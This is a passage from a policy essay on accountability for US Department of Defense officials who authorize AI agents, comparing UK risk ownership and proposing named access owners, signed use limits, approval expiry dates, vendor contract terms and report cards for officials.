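Officials may still face consequences despite the lack of public cases. Military law makes dereliction of duty an offense, and a superior could quietly pass an official over for promotion or move them to another job. Personnel records are mostly private, and auditors usually recommend repairs rather than discipline. Carroll argues that fear of blame for a breach makes officials overly cautious. If so, that fear seems to depend on what officials expect to happen, because they have no published cases to learn from. DoD could publish short accounts of past decisions,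 without names, to show officials what it considers a reasonable mistake.

### Who owns risk in the UK Ministry of Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence divides responsibility differently. In 2023 it replaced its accreditation process, in which a specialist accreditor judged whether a system was secure enough, with a policy called Secure by Design. Under the new policy, the senior responsible owner, who leads a program and answers for its results, shares responsibility for its cyber risk with the owners of the capability and the teams that deliver it.

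If the movement office were British, the program leader who wanted the agent would also own its risk. That leader could not blame a slow or careless accreditor and would have a reason to start on security early. But a leader under pressure to deliver may underestimate the danger, and specialists who only advise cannot stop the program the way an official can by withholding a signature.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) recommends choosing authorizing officials from the leadership of the organizations that own the mission or business, not just from CIO offices, so that one person weighs security against the mission's needs. An official chosen this way would resemble a British risk owner, except that DoD would still require formal approval before the system ran.

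Neither arrangement solves the three cases. A British program leader would also depend on a vendor's model, a shared platform and someone else's data. Naming one owner helps because it makes clear who has to explain a failure, but it does not give that person control over everything that could cause one.

### Names, limits, dates and contracts

The wrong-reader case would have been less likely if every access grant had a named owner. Each folder's entry would show who approved the agent's access, for what purpose and for which readers. If that person changed jobs, the grant would stop working until a successor accepted it. Requiring this for every agent would be too much work. Reviewing 12 grants for each of 100,000 agents, at five minutes per grant, would take about 57 person-years. The requirement is reasonable for grants that let an agent change shared records or read restricted data.

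Naming an owner for an agent's access is useful only if that person can see how the agent uses the access and can switch it off. Otherwise, it only adds another person to blame. The owner of the unit-location folder, for example, would need a weekly list of the people who received answers based on it.

Signed limits on use would help in the private's case. Before an agent could edit shared records, the private's commander would sign a page stating the agent's purpose, who could use it, how many changes it could make and who would check them. The software would enforce the limit on changes. The commander should sign because commanders can assign someone to do the checking. A private's click to accept ten pages of terms is weak evidence that the private understood them.

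The authorizing official could add a short paragraph on what remained unknown and why running the agent was still worthwhile. After an accident, an investigator could compare the decision with the evidence available at the time, without relying on the official's memory.

Expiry dates limit how long an approval continues after the official who signed it leaves. Suppose officials serve for two years and sign three-year approvals at random points in their terms. On average, each approval spends one year under the official who signed it and two under successors. A successor could have 90 days to adopt or change each approval for an agent that can act without a human check. Every such agent would then have a current official who had chosen to let it run, though a successor with 300 systems would have to start with the most dangerous ones.

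Contracts are the main way to make vendors answer for what they control. DoD could require notice before a model changes, test results for the new version, 60 days of continued access to the old one, and help with investigations. It could withhold part of the fee from a vendor that failed to give notice. Courtney also recommends a standard "AI bill of materials", a list of what an AI system contains. The 30-day target for new models makes the notice period harder to arrange, so the vendor might have to give DoD the model before its public release.

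Making a vendor pay for every harm its model contributes to would be unreasonable, because the vendor cannot see most military uses and has no say in which tools an office connects. A vendor facing that liability would raise its prices or refuse to sell. It is still fair to hold a vendor responsible for hiding a bad test result or changing a model without notice.

Carroll suggests cybersecurity report cards that would follow contractors and program managers from one program to the next. She does not include authorizing officials, but the idea could work for them if DoD judged them on more than their failures. If an official approved 100 systems and rated each at a 5% risk of serious failure, five such failures would match the ratings, while 15 would suggest that the official was rating risks too low. An official with no failures might be very careful or might be refusing systems that the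 mission needed, so the card would also have to record refusals and how long each decision took.
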